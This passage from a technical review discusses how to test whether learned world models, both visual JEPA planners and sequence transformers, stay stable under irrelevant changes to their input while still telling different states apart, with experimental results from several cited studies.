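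| Each moves 1.5 in the same directions as above | (2.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) | 6.25 and 2.25 | 12 | B |
| Both move 1.5 along the second number | (1, 1.5) and (3, 1.5) | 3.25 and 11.25 | 13.7 | A, not guaranteed |

With a shift of 0.5, the limits add up to less than the gap of 8, so A must stay ahead. With a shift of 1.5, they add up to more than 8, and the choice changes. The disturbance in the last row behaves like the lamp in the earlier toy example. It adds 2.25 to both costs, so their order stays the same, but the condition still fails because b_A and b_B depend only on the size of each shift and not on its direction. The condition is therefore sufficient to show that the choice is safe, but not necessary.

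### Planning with the cross-entropy method

The example assumes a fixed list of plans. Many planners for world models, including LeWM's, instead use the cross-entropy method (CEM), the search in rounds described earlier. CEM is named after cross-entropy, the measure of mismatch it reduces when it fits a probability distribution to good candidates.

The first round draws from a bell-shaped distribution over action sequences, centred on zero. In the setup of Maes and colleagues, each round draws 300 sequences, and the 30 with the lowest costs are the elites. The average and spread of the elites define the distribution for the next round. After up to 30 rounds on Push-T, or 10 on the other tasks, the average of the last distribution becomes the plan. The plan has five steps, each covering five time steps in the simulator. The agent carries out all 25 time steps before it looks at the scene again,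 so a disturbance in one picture can affect its behaviour for that long.

CEM does not always find the best plan, and the search becomes harder as the number of possible actions grows. CEM also makes stability harder to guarantee. Paired searches stay identical as long as they pick the same elites. To guarantee that they do, the cost gap between every elite and every rejected candidate must exceed the sum of their two limits. With 30 elites and 270 rejected candidates, 8,100 gaps must meet this condition in each round.

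The gaps also tend to shrink as the search narrows to similar plans, so the guarantee is likely to fail in later rounds. This may not matter much, because swapping one elite for a nearly identical sequence barely changes the average. A larger practical problem is that checking the condition requires both the clean and the changed input, and a robot with a dirty lens has only the changed one. An and colleagues therefore use the condition to analyse finished searches rather than to protect running ones.

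### Predicting the change in error

The actual change in error can be anywhere from zero to the ACPC, so An and colleagues tested how informative ACPC is in practice. They used LeWM models trained without added noise, with three training runs on each of four simulated tasks: Push-T, Reacher, Cube and TwoRoom, in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. For each of the 12 combinations of task and run, they added random noise of three strengths to recorded histories and computed the error drift, |ẽ − e|, over eight steps.

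An and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the drift and tested them on held-out trajectories. The baseline regression used noise strength, encoder distance and one-step ACPC. A second regression added the eight-step ACPC under the recorded actions. Controls instead added the eight-step ACPC under altered actions, to test whether the actions mattered or only the length of the rollout. The altered actions were all zero, taken from a different trajectory, or the right actions in shuffled order. For each combination, they kept whichever control did best on the test data, which gave the controls an advantage.

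The table shows the average error over three training runs in predicting the drift. The scale differs between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Baseline | With best altered-action control | With eight-step ACPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 2.32 | 2.01 | 0.88 |
| Push-T | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.51 |
| Reacher | 1.39 | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| Cube | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.51 |

Averaged over the tasks, adding eight-step ACPC reduced the error by 55.9 percent compared with the baseline and by 51.3 percent compared with the best control. It gave the lowest error in all 12 combinations. The reduction relative to the baseline ranged from about 80 percent on Reacher to about 24 percent on Push-T.

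Part of this success follows from the mathematics. The drift and the eight-step ACPC come from the same two rollouts, and one is an upper limit on the other, so they were certain to be related. The altered-action controls lack this advantage because their rollouts play no part in the drift. The result is still useful because it shows that encoder distance and a single predicted step miss much of what a disturbance does to a longer forecast. It also shows that a tester has to use the actions the agent took, since on Push-T eight steps under the wrong actions were hardly better than one step under the right ones.

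### Predicting the cost of a changed plan

In a separate planning experiment, An and colleagues ran paired CEM searches, one from a clean history and one from a noisy version of it. Each search used 64 candidates, 8 elites, 8 rounds and a five-step rollout. For each task and training run, they tested two LeWM models, one trained without noise and one with it, on 100 histories at three noise strengths.

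Let a be the plan from the clean history and ã the plan from the noisy one. The outcome, called selection regret, is the extra cost of ã when the model evaluates both plans from the clean history:

regret = max(0, C(ã) − C(a))

The maximum is needed because CEM is an imperfect search, and the noisy history sometimes leads to a plan with a lower clean cost.

The baseline regression used the noise strength, whether training had included noise, the one-step ACPC, and the gap between the two best candidate plans from the clean history. The expanded version added the five-step ACPC. Both ACPC values were the 90th percentile over the candidate plans, each rolled out under its own actions. An and colleagues fitted the regressions on three tasks and tested them on the fourth, measuring the error in log(1 + regret).

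Adding five-step ACPC reduced the error in all 12 test cases, by 15.2 percent on average. The gain was much smaller than for error drift, but the test was harder because the regression had to work on a task absent from its fitting data, and the two searches could consider different candidates. The improvement suggests that the link between unstable forecasts and harmful changes of plan carries over from one task to another, at least for LeWM and random noise. The experiment did not test whether a planner that used ACPC would reach more goals.

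### Stable forecasts and failed tasks

Neither limit guarantees that the forecasts are accurate. If two rollouts contain the same mistake, the cost limit may only guarantee that the planner makes the same wrong choice from both inputs.

Selection regret has a similar weakness, because it is calculated from the model's own predicted costs. *D-JEPA* (2026), a paper on matching world models to the decisions that planners make with them, records a case in which LeWM predicted a final distance from the goal of 0.2027 for one candidate plan and 0.2167 for another. The first plan failed and the second succeeded. A disturbance that made the planner switch from the first to the second would count as regret, even though the switch would have made the attempt succeed.

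Comparing forecasts with the real future, as LRC does, fills part of this gap, but it isn't enough to determine whether the agent will succeed. In the CartPole tests of *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, LeWM's ten-step rollouts from pixels had an LRC of 96.7 percent, but its reward was 151, compared with 757 for a version that received the true physical variables. A variant of TD-MPC2, which learns a policy along with its world model, got a reward of 865, although its 30-step rollouts had an LRC of 5 percent.

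Even perfect forecasts can lead to poor plans. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the real simulator on 16 robot-arm tasks and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from a target. With a five-step rollout, plans succeeded 92 percent of the time for targets five steps ahead but 41 percent of the time for targets twenty steps ahead. With no prediction error and no encoder for a nuisance to disturb, the planner still failed because the score rewards getting closer to the target right away, while many tasks need a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping.

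Longer rollouts can help a planner reach a distant goal. With a learned model, Alrasheed and colleagues raised the success rate from 30 to 47 percent by extending the rollout from five steps to thirty. But a longer rollout also gives a disturbance more steps to grow. Alrasheed and colleagues did not disturb the inputs, and An and colleagues followed disturbances for no more than eight steps, so neither study shows how much of the gain would remain if the lighting changed. Giving the planner subgoals five steps ahead kept the rollout short and raised success further, to 76 percent. However, those subgoals came from an expert's demonstration of the same task, which a robot facing a new task would not have.

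## How can a test tell a stable state from an empty one?

A model that outputs the same internal state for every input, like the constant encoder in the toy example, passes every stability test. But it is useless for planning, because every plan ends at the same predicted state and gets the same score. This is the main objection to using stability as the only criterion.

### Total collapse

JEPA training is prone to this failure. In *VJEPA*, Huang proves that the best solution of the training objective is not collapsed, under assumptions that include a target encoder that gives different outputs for at least two inputs. But the target encoder is itself a copy of the encoder being trained, so the proof does not rule out both collapsing together.

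Most JEPAs therefore need an extra mechanism to discourage collapse. LeWM uses SIGReg, while *No Gaussian Required* (2026) trains the model to identify which action led from one internal state to the next. A constant encoder can't do better than chance at this, because every transition looks the same.

### Partial collapse

An encoder can also lose some facts and keep others. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, tested this on small synthetic games, including a version of Pong with a ball, two bats and a scoreboard. Six numbers describe the true state, excluding velocities, and the internal state has 192, so it had plenty of room for all six. They froze each encoder and trained strong neural-network probes to recover each fact. In the table, an error of 1 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average.

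| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWM with default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| SMWM, trained to infer actions | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

LeWM kept the slowly changing scoreboard and lost everything else, even with SIGReg switched on. SMWM kept only the bats, which the agent controls. MotionJEPA is also trained to predict a summary of the difference between consecutive frames, which encourages it to keep whatever moves. The missing facts were available before training began (first row), so training removed them.

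Tuning LeWM's settings reduced the ball error in Pong to 0.163 but did not solve the problem in the two more complex games. In one of them, a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus. With the default settings, the probe error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1.0, but the training loss did not indicate a problem.

*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a penalty such as SIGReg can miss an empty state. The penalty measures how the internal states are distributed over a batch of pictures, but not how they depend on the agent's actions. If the pictures differ in any way, an encoder can spread out its states by recording only that difference. Counting the directions in which the states vary has the same weakness. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) reports a model that passed such a count even though a linear probe recovered almost nothing from its states.

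Losing facts in this way can make planning fail. Karmann and colleagues trained models on four control tasks with a wood-grain background that stayed fixed during each episode and changed between episodes. On Push-T, LeWM reached 4.0 percent of its goals, while MotionJEPA reached 78.4 percent.

A partly collapsed state can still look very stable. If the scoreboard stays readable under noise, the LeWM encoder's state in Pong may barely change across noisy test pairs, and frames with different scores would still have clearly different states. To detect the missing information, a tester has to compare frames in which the ball or the bats are in different places. Avoiding total collapse is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a planner that relies on distances between states, as *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) also concludes.

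### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Researchers found the same problem earlier in image classifiers. Most work on attacks against classifiers was on small changes that leave a picture's content the same to a human but change the classifier's answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the reverse case, in which the content changes but the classifier's output does not.

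Researchers built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a set of class scores and a remainder that plays no part in the decision. They combined the class scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network in reverse to produce a new picture. The new pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first, across all 1,000 categories. The classifier was about as accurate as standard ones on ordinary test images, so its accuracy did not reveal this weakness. A standard network, ResNet-152, showed the same weakness when they searched for pictures with matching scores.

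Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the usual training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. If the background is enough to identify most pictures of cows, a classifier can ignore much of the cow.

Later work found that training for stability can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more vulnerable to changes of content than undefended classifiers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered images enough that human labellers assigned them a different class, but kept the changes within the range where some classifiers provably never change their answer.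 Because of that guarantee, those classifiers kept their original answers, which were now wrong.

A world model trained to ignore all small pixel changes could fail in the same way, because a small rotation of the block in Push-T also changes few pixels.

### The adjusted invariance metric

One remedy is to compare the effect of a nuisance with the difference between objects. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, do this for image networks using cosine similarity. Their adjusted invariance is:

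adjusted invariance = (I − U) / (1 − U)

I is the average similarity between a standard view of an object and an altered view of the same object, for example one rotated by 60 degrees. U is the average similarity between a standard view of one object and an altered view of another. A result of 1 means the alteration has no effect on the state's direction, and 0 means it affects the direction as much as changing the object does.

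Suppose one encoder has I = 0.95 and U = 0.90, and another has I = 0.80 and U = 0.20. The first looks more stable judged by I alone, but its adjusted invariance is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, because the first encoder gives similar states even to different objects. For a constant encoder, I and U are both 1, so adjusted invariance is undefined.

Biscione and Bowers trained eight networks on rendered objects from ten classes and tested them on ten new classes. Networks trained with a given alteration, such as rotation or a change of brightness, had high adjusted invariance to it even for the new objects. Networks trained without alterations often had nearly the same internal state for different altered objects, such as a car rotated by 90 degrees and a horse rotated by 5 degrees.

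Because U is an average, the metric can miss partial collapse. Suppose every pair among ten objects has a similarity of 0.2, and the encoder then merges two of the objects completely. Only one of the 45 pairs changes, so U rises from 0.20 to 0.22. With I at 0.80, the adjusted invariance falls only from 0.75 to 0.74, even though the encoder can no longer distinguish those two objects.

### Invariance Radius and Separation Rate

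An and colleagues apply the same idea to rollouts and count separate pairs instead of averaging their distances. Their test has two scores.

The Invariance Radius (IR) summarizes how far a disturbance moves the rollouts. It is the 90th percentile, across 100 recorded histories, of each history's average eight-step ACPC divided by s, the median distance that the encoded state moves between consecutive clean frames:

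IR = 90th percentile of (average ACPC / s)

If a history's average ACPC is 1 and its state normally moves by 2 per step, its value is 0.5. Lower is more stable.

The Separation Rate (SR) checks whether different states stay further apart than this radius. For each history, the tester finds a nearby history with a different state label, rolls both forward under the same actions, and divides the distance between the two rollouts by s. Calling the result D:

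SR = share of histories with D > IR + 0.10

For example, with a radius of 0.8, a pair counts as separate if its rollouts are more than 0.9 typical steps apart. In a fully collapsed model, every D is 0 and so is the SR.

The labels come from the simulator. On Push-T, An and colleagues split the block's horizontal position, vertical position and angle at their medians, which gives eight possible labels. On TwoRoom, the label records only whether the agent is in the left or right half of the recorded positions. The other history must also be reasonably close in its full true state, because telling opposite ends of a room apart would be too easy. On TwoRoom, 61 of the 100 histories had a suitable partner.

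### Removing LeWM's anti-collapse term

To test whether SR detects collapse, An and colleagues trained LeWM on TwoRoom with four weights for SIGReg, keeping everything else the same. They measured IR and SR under very faint noise (standard deviation 0.005) and planning success on clean pictures.

| SIGReg weight | Median distance between states | IR | SR | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 33.3% |
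| 0.01 | 17.2 | 1.026 | 0.967 | 96.3% |
| 0.02 | 17.6 | 0.144 | 0.984 | 99.3% |
| 0.03 | 18.7 | 0.138 | 0.984 | 98.0% |

Without SIGReg, the states collapsed almost to a single point. Someone choosing by IR alone would have picked this model, even though it reached only a third of its goals. SR shows the collapse, since only 4 of the 61 pairs counted as separate, compared with 59 or 60 in the other models.

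Collapse also shrinks the normal movement s, but dividing by s did not prevent the misleading IR. One likely reason is that ACPC compares predicted states, whereas s comes from the encodings of real frames. If the predictor gives nearly the same forecast for every input, ACPC can shrink much further than s.

The experiment used one training run per weight, but the difference is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The collapse was almost total, so the experiment does not show how well SR detects partial collapse.

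### Screening models trained with noise

An and colleagues then tested whether the two scores can identify models that still work when the input is noisy. For each of four tasks, they trained LeWM without noise and at each of eight maximum noise strengths from 0.01 to 0.08. They did three training runs for each combination, which gave 108 models. They tested planning with noise of strength 0.08 on the observations.

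The table compares models trained without noise ("untreated") with models trained using the noise setting that did best on each task. Relative IR is a model's IR divided by the IR of the untreated model from the same training run, so every untreated model has a relative IR of 1.

| Task | Untreated: points lost to noise | Success under noise: untreated → best | Relative IR of best | SR: untreated → best |
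|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25.9 | 68.8% → 97.1% | 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.98 |
| Push-T | 74.6 | 7.2% → 86.8% | 0.11 | 0.28 → 1.00 |
| Reacher | 41.0 | 18.2% → 83.3% | 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.99 |
| Cube | 22.1 | 43.1% → 66.0% | 0.26 | 0.07 → 0.98 |

Qiao and colleagues found similar losses with their own LeWM models and slightly stronger noise, so the weakness is not limited to one set of training runs. Success fell by 22.7 percentage points on TwoRoom, 80.7 on Push-T, 43.8 on Reacher and 20.6 on Cube. On Reacher, An and colleagues' noise training also raised success on clean pictures, from 59.2 percent to between 76 and 82 percent, so part of the gain there is unrelated to stability.

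The untreated Cube models had an SR of 0.07, almost the same as the collapsed TwoRoom model, but for a different reason. Noise moved their rollouts so far that the radius exceeded the distance between most pairs of states, even though the states were not too close together. An and colleagues found that noise training raised SR mainly by shrinking the radius, and that the distances between differently labelled states changed little. A low SR can therefore mean either collapse or high sensitivity to noise, and a tester needs to report the distances themselves to show which it is.

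To turn the scores into a pass mark, An and colleagues defined success as recovering at least 80 percent of the possible improvement under noise and losing no more than 5 percentage points on clean pictures. They then chose thresholds for relative IR and SR on some tasks and applied them to the others. Thirteen of the 14 ways to divide the tasks gave the same rule, that a model passes if its relative IR is at most 0.3 and its SR is at least 0.95.

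When they used two or three tasks to choose the thresholds, the balanced accuracy on the remaining tasks was 0.900. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good models accepted and the share of bad models rejected, so guessing would give 0.5. When they used only one task, balanced accuracy averaged 0.855 and fell as low as 0.723. The lowest result came from choosing the thresholds on Reacher. Noise training shrank the radius so much on that task that the procedure chose a stricter IR threshold of 0.1, which rejected many good models on other tasks. The usual threshold of 0.3 was the highest value they tried, so a looser one might work better.

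### Blurred and low-resolution pictures

A further test used blurred and low-resolution pictures, which the models had not seen in training. An and colleagues compared 24 pairs of models, each consisting of an untreated model and one trained with the strongest noise. They combined the two scores into one:

S = min[ (0.3 − relative IR) / 0.3, (SR − 0.95) / 0.95 ]

A higher S should mean that the noise-trained model copes better with the new disturbance. This was correct in 22 of the 24 comparisons, counting a model as better if its success improved by at least 5 percentage points without a large loss on clean pictures. In the other two, S rose but success improved by only 4 points.

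The result supports IR more than it supports the combination. An untreated model has a relative IR of 1, so its first term is −2.33, while the second term cannot fall below −1. The noise-trained model therefore gets a higher S exactly when its relative IR is below 1, whatever its SR, and IR alone gives the same 22 correct answers. SR made no difference in the noise experiment either, because all 77 models that passed the IR threshold also passed the SR threshold. The evidence that SR detects something IR does not comes from the collapse experiment.

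The thresholds did not carry over well to blur and low resolution. Of the 15 noise-trained models that met the success criterion, only the six on Reacher would have passed both thresholds. On TwoRoom, one model gained 36 percentage points under blur with a relative IR of 0.78 and an SR of 0.26. An and colleagues used the scores here only to compare models, and the results suggest that the thresholds have to be reset for each kind of disturbance.

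### Dependence on labels

Unlike ACPC, SR needs state labels, so the full test depends on ground truth. It needs less ground truth than an accuracy test, because the tester has to know that two states differ in some relevant way but doesn't have to recover any fact's value from the internal state.

SR also tests only the distinctions that the labels make. On TwoRoom, a model that kept the agent's horizontal position but lost its vertical position could pass, because the label doesn't depend on vertical position. The labels for Reacher use only the speeds of the arm's joints. Median splits are also crude, since they can give different labels to two nearly identical positions on either side of the median and the same label to two positions far apart.

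The label describes where each recorded history ended under its own actions, but the test rolls both histories forward under the same actions. Suppose an agent starts from the same place in two recordings and goes left in one and right in the other. The endpoints have different labels, but a perfect model would predict the same future for both under the same actions, and SR would score this as a failure. The high scores in the experiments suggest that such pairs were rare. Labelling the states before the rollout, or simulating both histories under the shared actions, would avoid the problem.

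The thresholds depend on ground truth in another way, because An and colleagues chose them using planning success. The thresholds also worked on tasks that were not used to choose them, but An and colleagues tested them only on LeWM models. PLDM, the earlier JEPA, showed the same general pattern of lower IR, higher SR and better planning after noise training. Calculating a relative IR always requires an untreated model of the same kind for comparison.

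### Separation between actions

Qiao and colleagues measure separation without state labels. From one starting state, they predict the results of 12 different action sequences and average the distances between the predicted changes in state. They then add noise to the picture and measure how far the prediction for each sequence moves:

action-to-nuisance ratio = average distance between actions / average shift due to noise

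A constant state has a ratio of 0, because every action leads to the same prediction. On Push-T, the ratio was 2.35 for LeWM and 19.23 for AVL-JEPA, which adds training to infer actions and ignore noise.

A higher ratio does not always mean better choices. On TwoRoom, adding only the action training lowered LeWM's ratio from 2.2 to 2.0. Yet the same training cut the relative shortfall in real movement from 0.162 to 0.088 when Qiao and colleagues used the noisy predictions to pick the sequence that would move the agent furthest.

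The ratio also measures only differences that the agent's actions produce. In Pong, the SMWM encoder retained information about the bats but not the ball. It could still score well on this ratio, because different actions move the bats to different places, but an agent using it would lack the information about the ball needed to choose where to move them.

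## How is stability tested when the irrelevant input is a route or a wording?

A sequence model receives a list of symbols, called tokens, instead of pictures. The tokens may be turns in a taxi ride, moves in a board game or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict the next one. Many lists lead to the same true state, just as a taxi can reach one corner by two routes and two sentences can state the same fact. The nuisance is the route or the wording, so a tester makes a test pair by choosing two sequences that lead to the same state instead of altering a picture.

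### When do two histories count as the same?

For routes and games, researchers often describe the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or marks the token as invalid. On a street map, for example, each corner is a state and each turn is a token, and a turn is invalid if there is no street in that direction.

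The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, identifies states without looking inside the automaton. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both:

h ~ h′ if, for every continuation x, hx is valid exactly when h′x is valid

Each group of equivalent histories corresponds to one state of the smallest automaton that follows the same rules. If two histories lead to different states, some continuation is valid after only one of them. This equivalence resembles bisimulation, but it compares only which continuations are allowed, not rewards.

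On a small map of one-way streets, a taxi reaches corner C by driving east and then north, or north and then east. From C it can only go east and then south. A taxi that drives north twice reaches corner D, where it can only go east and then north. Here are the continuations that three models allow after each history.

| Model | After east, north (C) | After north, east (C) | After north, north (D) | Result |
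|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | east, south | east, south | east, north | treats both routes to C alike and tells C from D |
| Route-dependent | east, south | east, north | east, north | treats the two routes to C differently |
| Merged | east, south | east, south | east, south | treats both routes to C alike but confuses C with D |

All three models would pass a test of the next turn alone at these corners, because every continuation begins with east and the errors appear one turn later.

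Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme case in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A model that chooses columns at random, without any information about the board, still makes a legal next move in more than 99 percent of positions.

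### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted after a history if the model gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold, usually 1 percent.

Compression tests stability with pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The tester checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both histories. A pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and the compression score is the average over all pairs.

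Distinction tests separation, which visual world models need for the same reason. For two different states q₁ and q₂, the boundary is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂. In the example, the boundary from C to D contains only "east, south". The model has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations that it accepts after a history leading to q₁ but not after one leading to q₂. Two scores compare them:

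- Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- Distinction precision is the share of the model's boundary that is really valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂.

The merged model has perfect compression, but its distinction recall for C and D is 0. It is like an encoder that gives every picture the same internal state, except that its inputs are sequences.

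The compression test is strict. For routes, Vafa and colleagues draw 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and check them after the other, and a single failure gives the pair a score of 0. If each continuation had an independent 2.3 percent chance of failing, about half of all pairs would fail. A score of 0.50 can therefore come from a model that treats equivalent histories alike most of the time. The threshold makes the test stricter, because a turn with a probability of 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other counts as a disagreement.

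### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated three sets of routes between such points: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy"), and random walks. They then trained transformers on each set. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and it can use every earlier token to predict the next one.

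Table: results for the best model trained on each set of routes.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model shows most clearly why compression needs its own test. A linear probe recovered the taxi's position from the model's last layer almost every time, and the model nearly always told different states apart, but it treated equivalent histories differently in half of the pairs. When the test covered only one turn ahead, its compression score was 100 percent.

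Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

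To test whether this mattered in practice, they added detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and had the model continue from there.

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
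| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues take the match between these results and their scores as evidence that the scores measure something useful. But the comparison can't show that compression is the cause, because the random-walk model also had far better distinction scores and had seen wandering routes throughout its training. For the other two models, a detour led to situations they had rarely encountered.

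Training on efficient routes may lower the distinction scores for another reason. A model that has seen only shortest paths is likely to give a legal but wasteful turn a very low probability, and the test counts that turn as rejected. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, describe the same problem in chess, where a model trained on skilled games cannot distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. They also object that the threshold is arbitrary and that the method requires the true world to be a finite automaton.

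### Othello and seating puzzles

In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The championship model had a compression score of 0.00, a distinction precision of 0.65 and a distinction recall of 0.27. The synthetic-game model scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 on the same three measures. Both models produced only valid games when they chose every move themselves. When random legal moves replaced 10 percent of their choices, the share of valid games fell to 5 percent for the championship model and 97 percent for the synthetic-game model. A transformer can therefore learn to treat different routes to the same state alike, at least with suitable training data.

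The last experiment asked general-purpose language models about three people sitting in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the true state is the set of arrangements that remain. Two different lists of statements can leave the same set, and any further statement is then consistent with both lists or with neither.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Compression scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 70B to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are not evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

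Low compression in this experiment may also reflect ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model is unaffected by which of two equivalent lists of statements it reads, but gets a random 10 percent of its yes-or-no answers wrong. Its answers to the same question after the two lists would differ 18 percent of the time. The test used five further statements, and the chance of agreement on all five is 0.82⁵, so this model would score only 0.37. Asking the same questions twice after an identical list would show how much of the disagreement comes from such errors, just as repeated planner runs on a clean picture show how much plans vary without a nuisance.

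### Longer training and a different objective

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-walk experiment in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, using six passes through the data instead of one because the models were still improving after the first. The paper compares ordinary next-token training (GPT) with three alternatives, MTP, JTP and NextLat. MTP and JTP also train the model to predict tokens further ahead. NextLat trains the model to make its next internal state predictable from the current state and the next token, much as a JEPA does.

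| Training method | Next turn is legal | Compression | Effective rank of internal states | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| MTP | 100% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| JTP | 100% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

Longer training probably explains most of the rise from 0.50 to 0.65 in the score under ordinary training, but the problem remained. Across these models, compression scores poorly predicted how well they handled detours. JTP had half of GPT's compression score and handled detours slightly better, while MTP had almost the same score as GPT and handled them much better. All four models trained on the same routes, so this comparison avoids the main confounder in the 2024 experiment, though four models are too few to establish a general rule.

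Effective rank estimates how many directions a model's internal states spread over. The two models with low effective rank did best on detours. However, effective rank measures how compact the states are overall, without comparing the states that two routes to the same corner produce.

Teoh and colleagues argue that little pushes transformers to represent equivalent histories alike, because they can always look up earlier tokens instead of summarizing them. They prove that if a model perfectly predicts both the next token and its own next state, its state is sufficient for predicting the tokens that follow. A state that stored the entire route would also meet both conditions, so the state need not be minimal. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the improvement with NextLat, which is an experimental result.

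### The inductive-bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as the 2024 metrics, tests how a model learns new tasks. The test assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to every true state, fine-tunes the model on a few labelled sequences, and records its predictions for other sequences. It then repeats this with new random labels. A model that organizes its knowledge by state should give the same label to every history that leads to the same state.

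Writing m_D(x) for the prediction on sequence x after training on the small dataset D, the two scores start from these probabilities:

- R-IB, for respecting state: the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state.
- D-IB, for distinguishing state: the probability that m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) when they lead to different states.

The reported scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. A model that always gives the same answer scores high on R-IB and low on D-IB.

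One test world was a line with five positions, where the tokens were left, right and stay. The transformer's preferred next move was always legal, but its R-IB was 0.48 and its D-IB was 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that must store the past in a fixed-size memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The LSTM's higher scores fit Teoh and colleagues' explanation of why transformers struggle.

The transformer trained to predict Othello moves had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. A transformer with no Othello training, given the same small labelled datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Othello training therefore did not make the network more likely to treat two move sequences that led to the same board alike, and it made the network more likely to confuse different boards.

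Further tests suggest why. For every kind of network, predictions for two different boards were more alike when the boards had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Such a model merges states that differ only in what can happen later, like corners C and D in the small map. Next-token training encourages this form of partial collapse because it rewards getting the next move right.

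The same paper extends the method to continuous states. The predictions of a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits explained over 99.99 percent of the variance in the planets' positions. After fine-tuning on small datasets based on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, the transformer gave different predictions for orbits in very similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and fitted a formula to its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas all differed, and none was Newton's law.

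The probe changes the network's weights, so it measures how the model generalizes from new examples rather than how much a frozen model's internal state differs between two histories.

### Why outputs are only indirect evidence

Compression, distinction and the inductive-bias probe all use predictions. Two internal states can differ greatly and still lead to the same predictions, so a good compression score doesn't show that the states are close. In a transformer, two routes can also give the same state at the last token but different later predictions, because those predictions also depend on the states for earlier tokens. Comparing only the last state may miss this difference.

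*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives a small example of how far outputs and internal states can diverge. It tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on the same counting task in five wordings, where the correct answer was 10. It read a count from the network's state just before layer 26 by applying the model's own output step to that state early.

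| Wording | Count in the internal state | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

An output test would rate "how many" and "tally" as a stable pair, although the internal count changed between them, and would rate the original wording and "how many" as unstable, although the internal count stayed the same. This evidence comes from one task in one small model, and two states that give the same count may differ in other ways.

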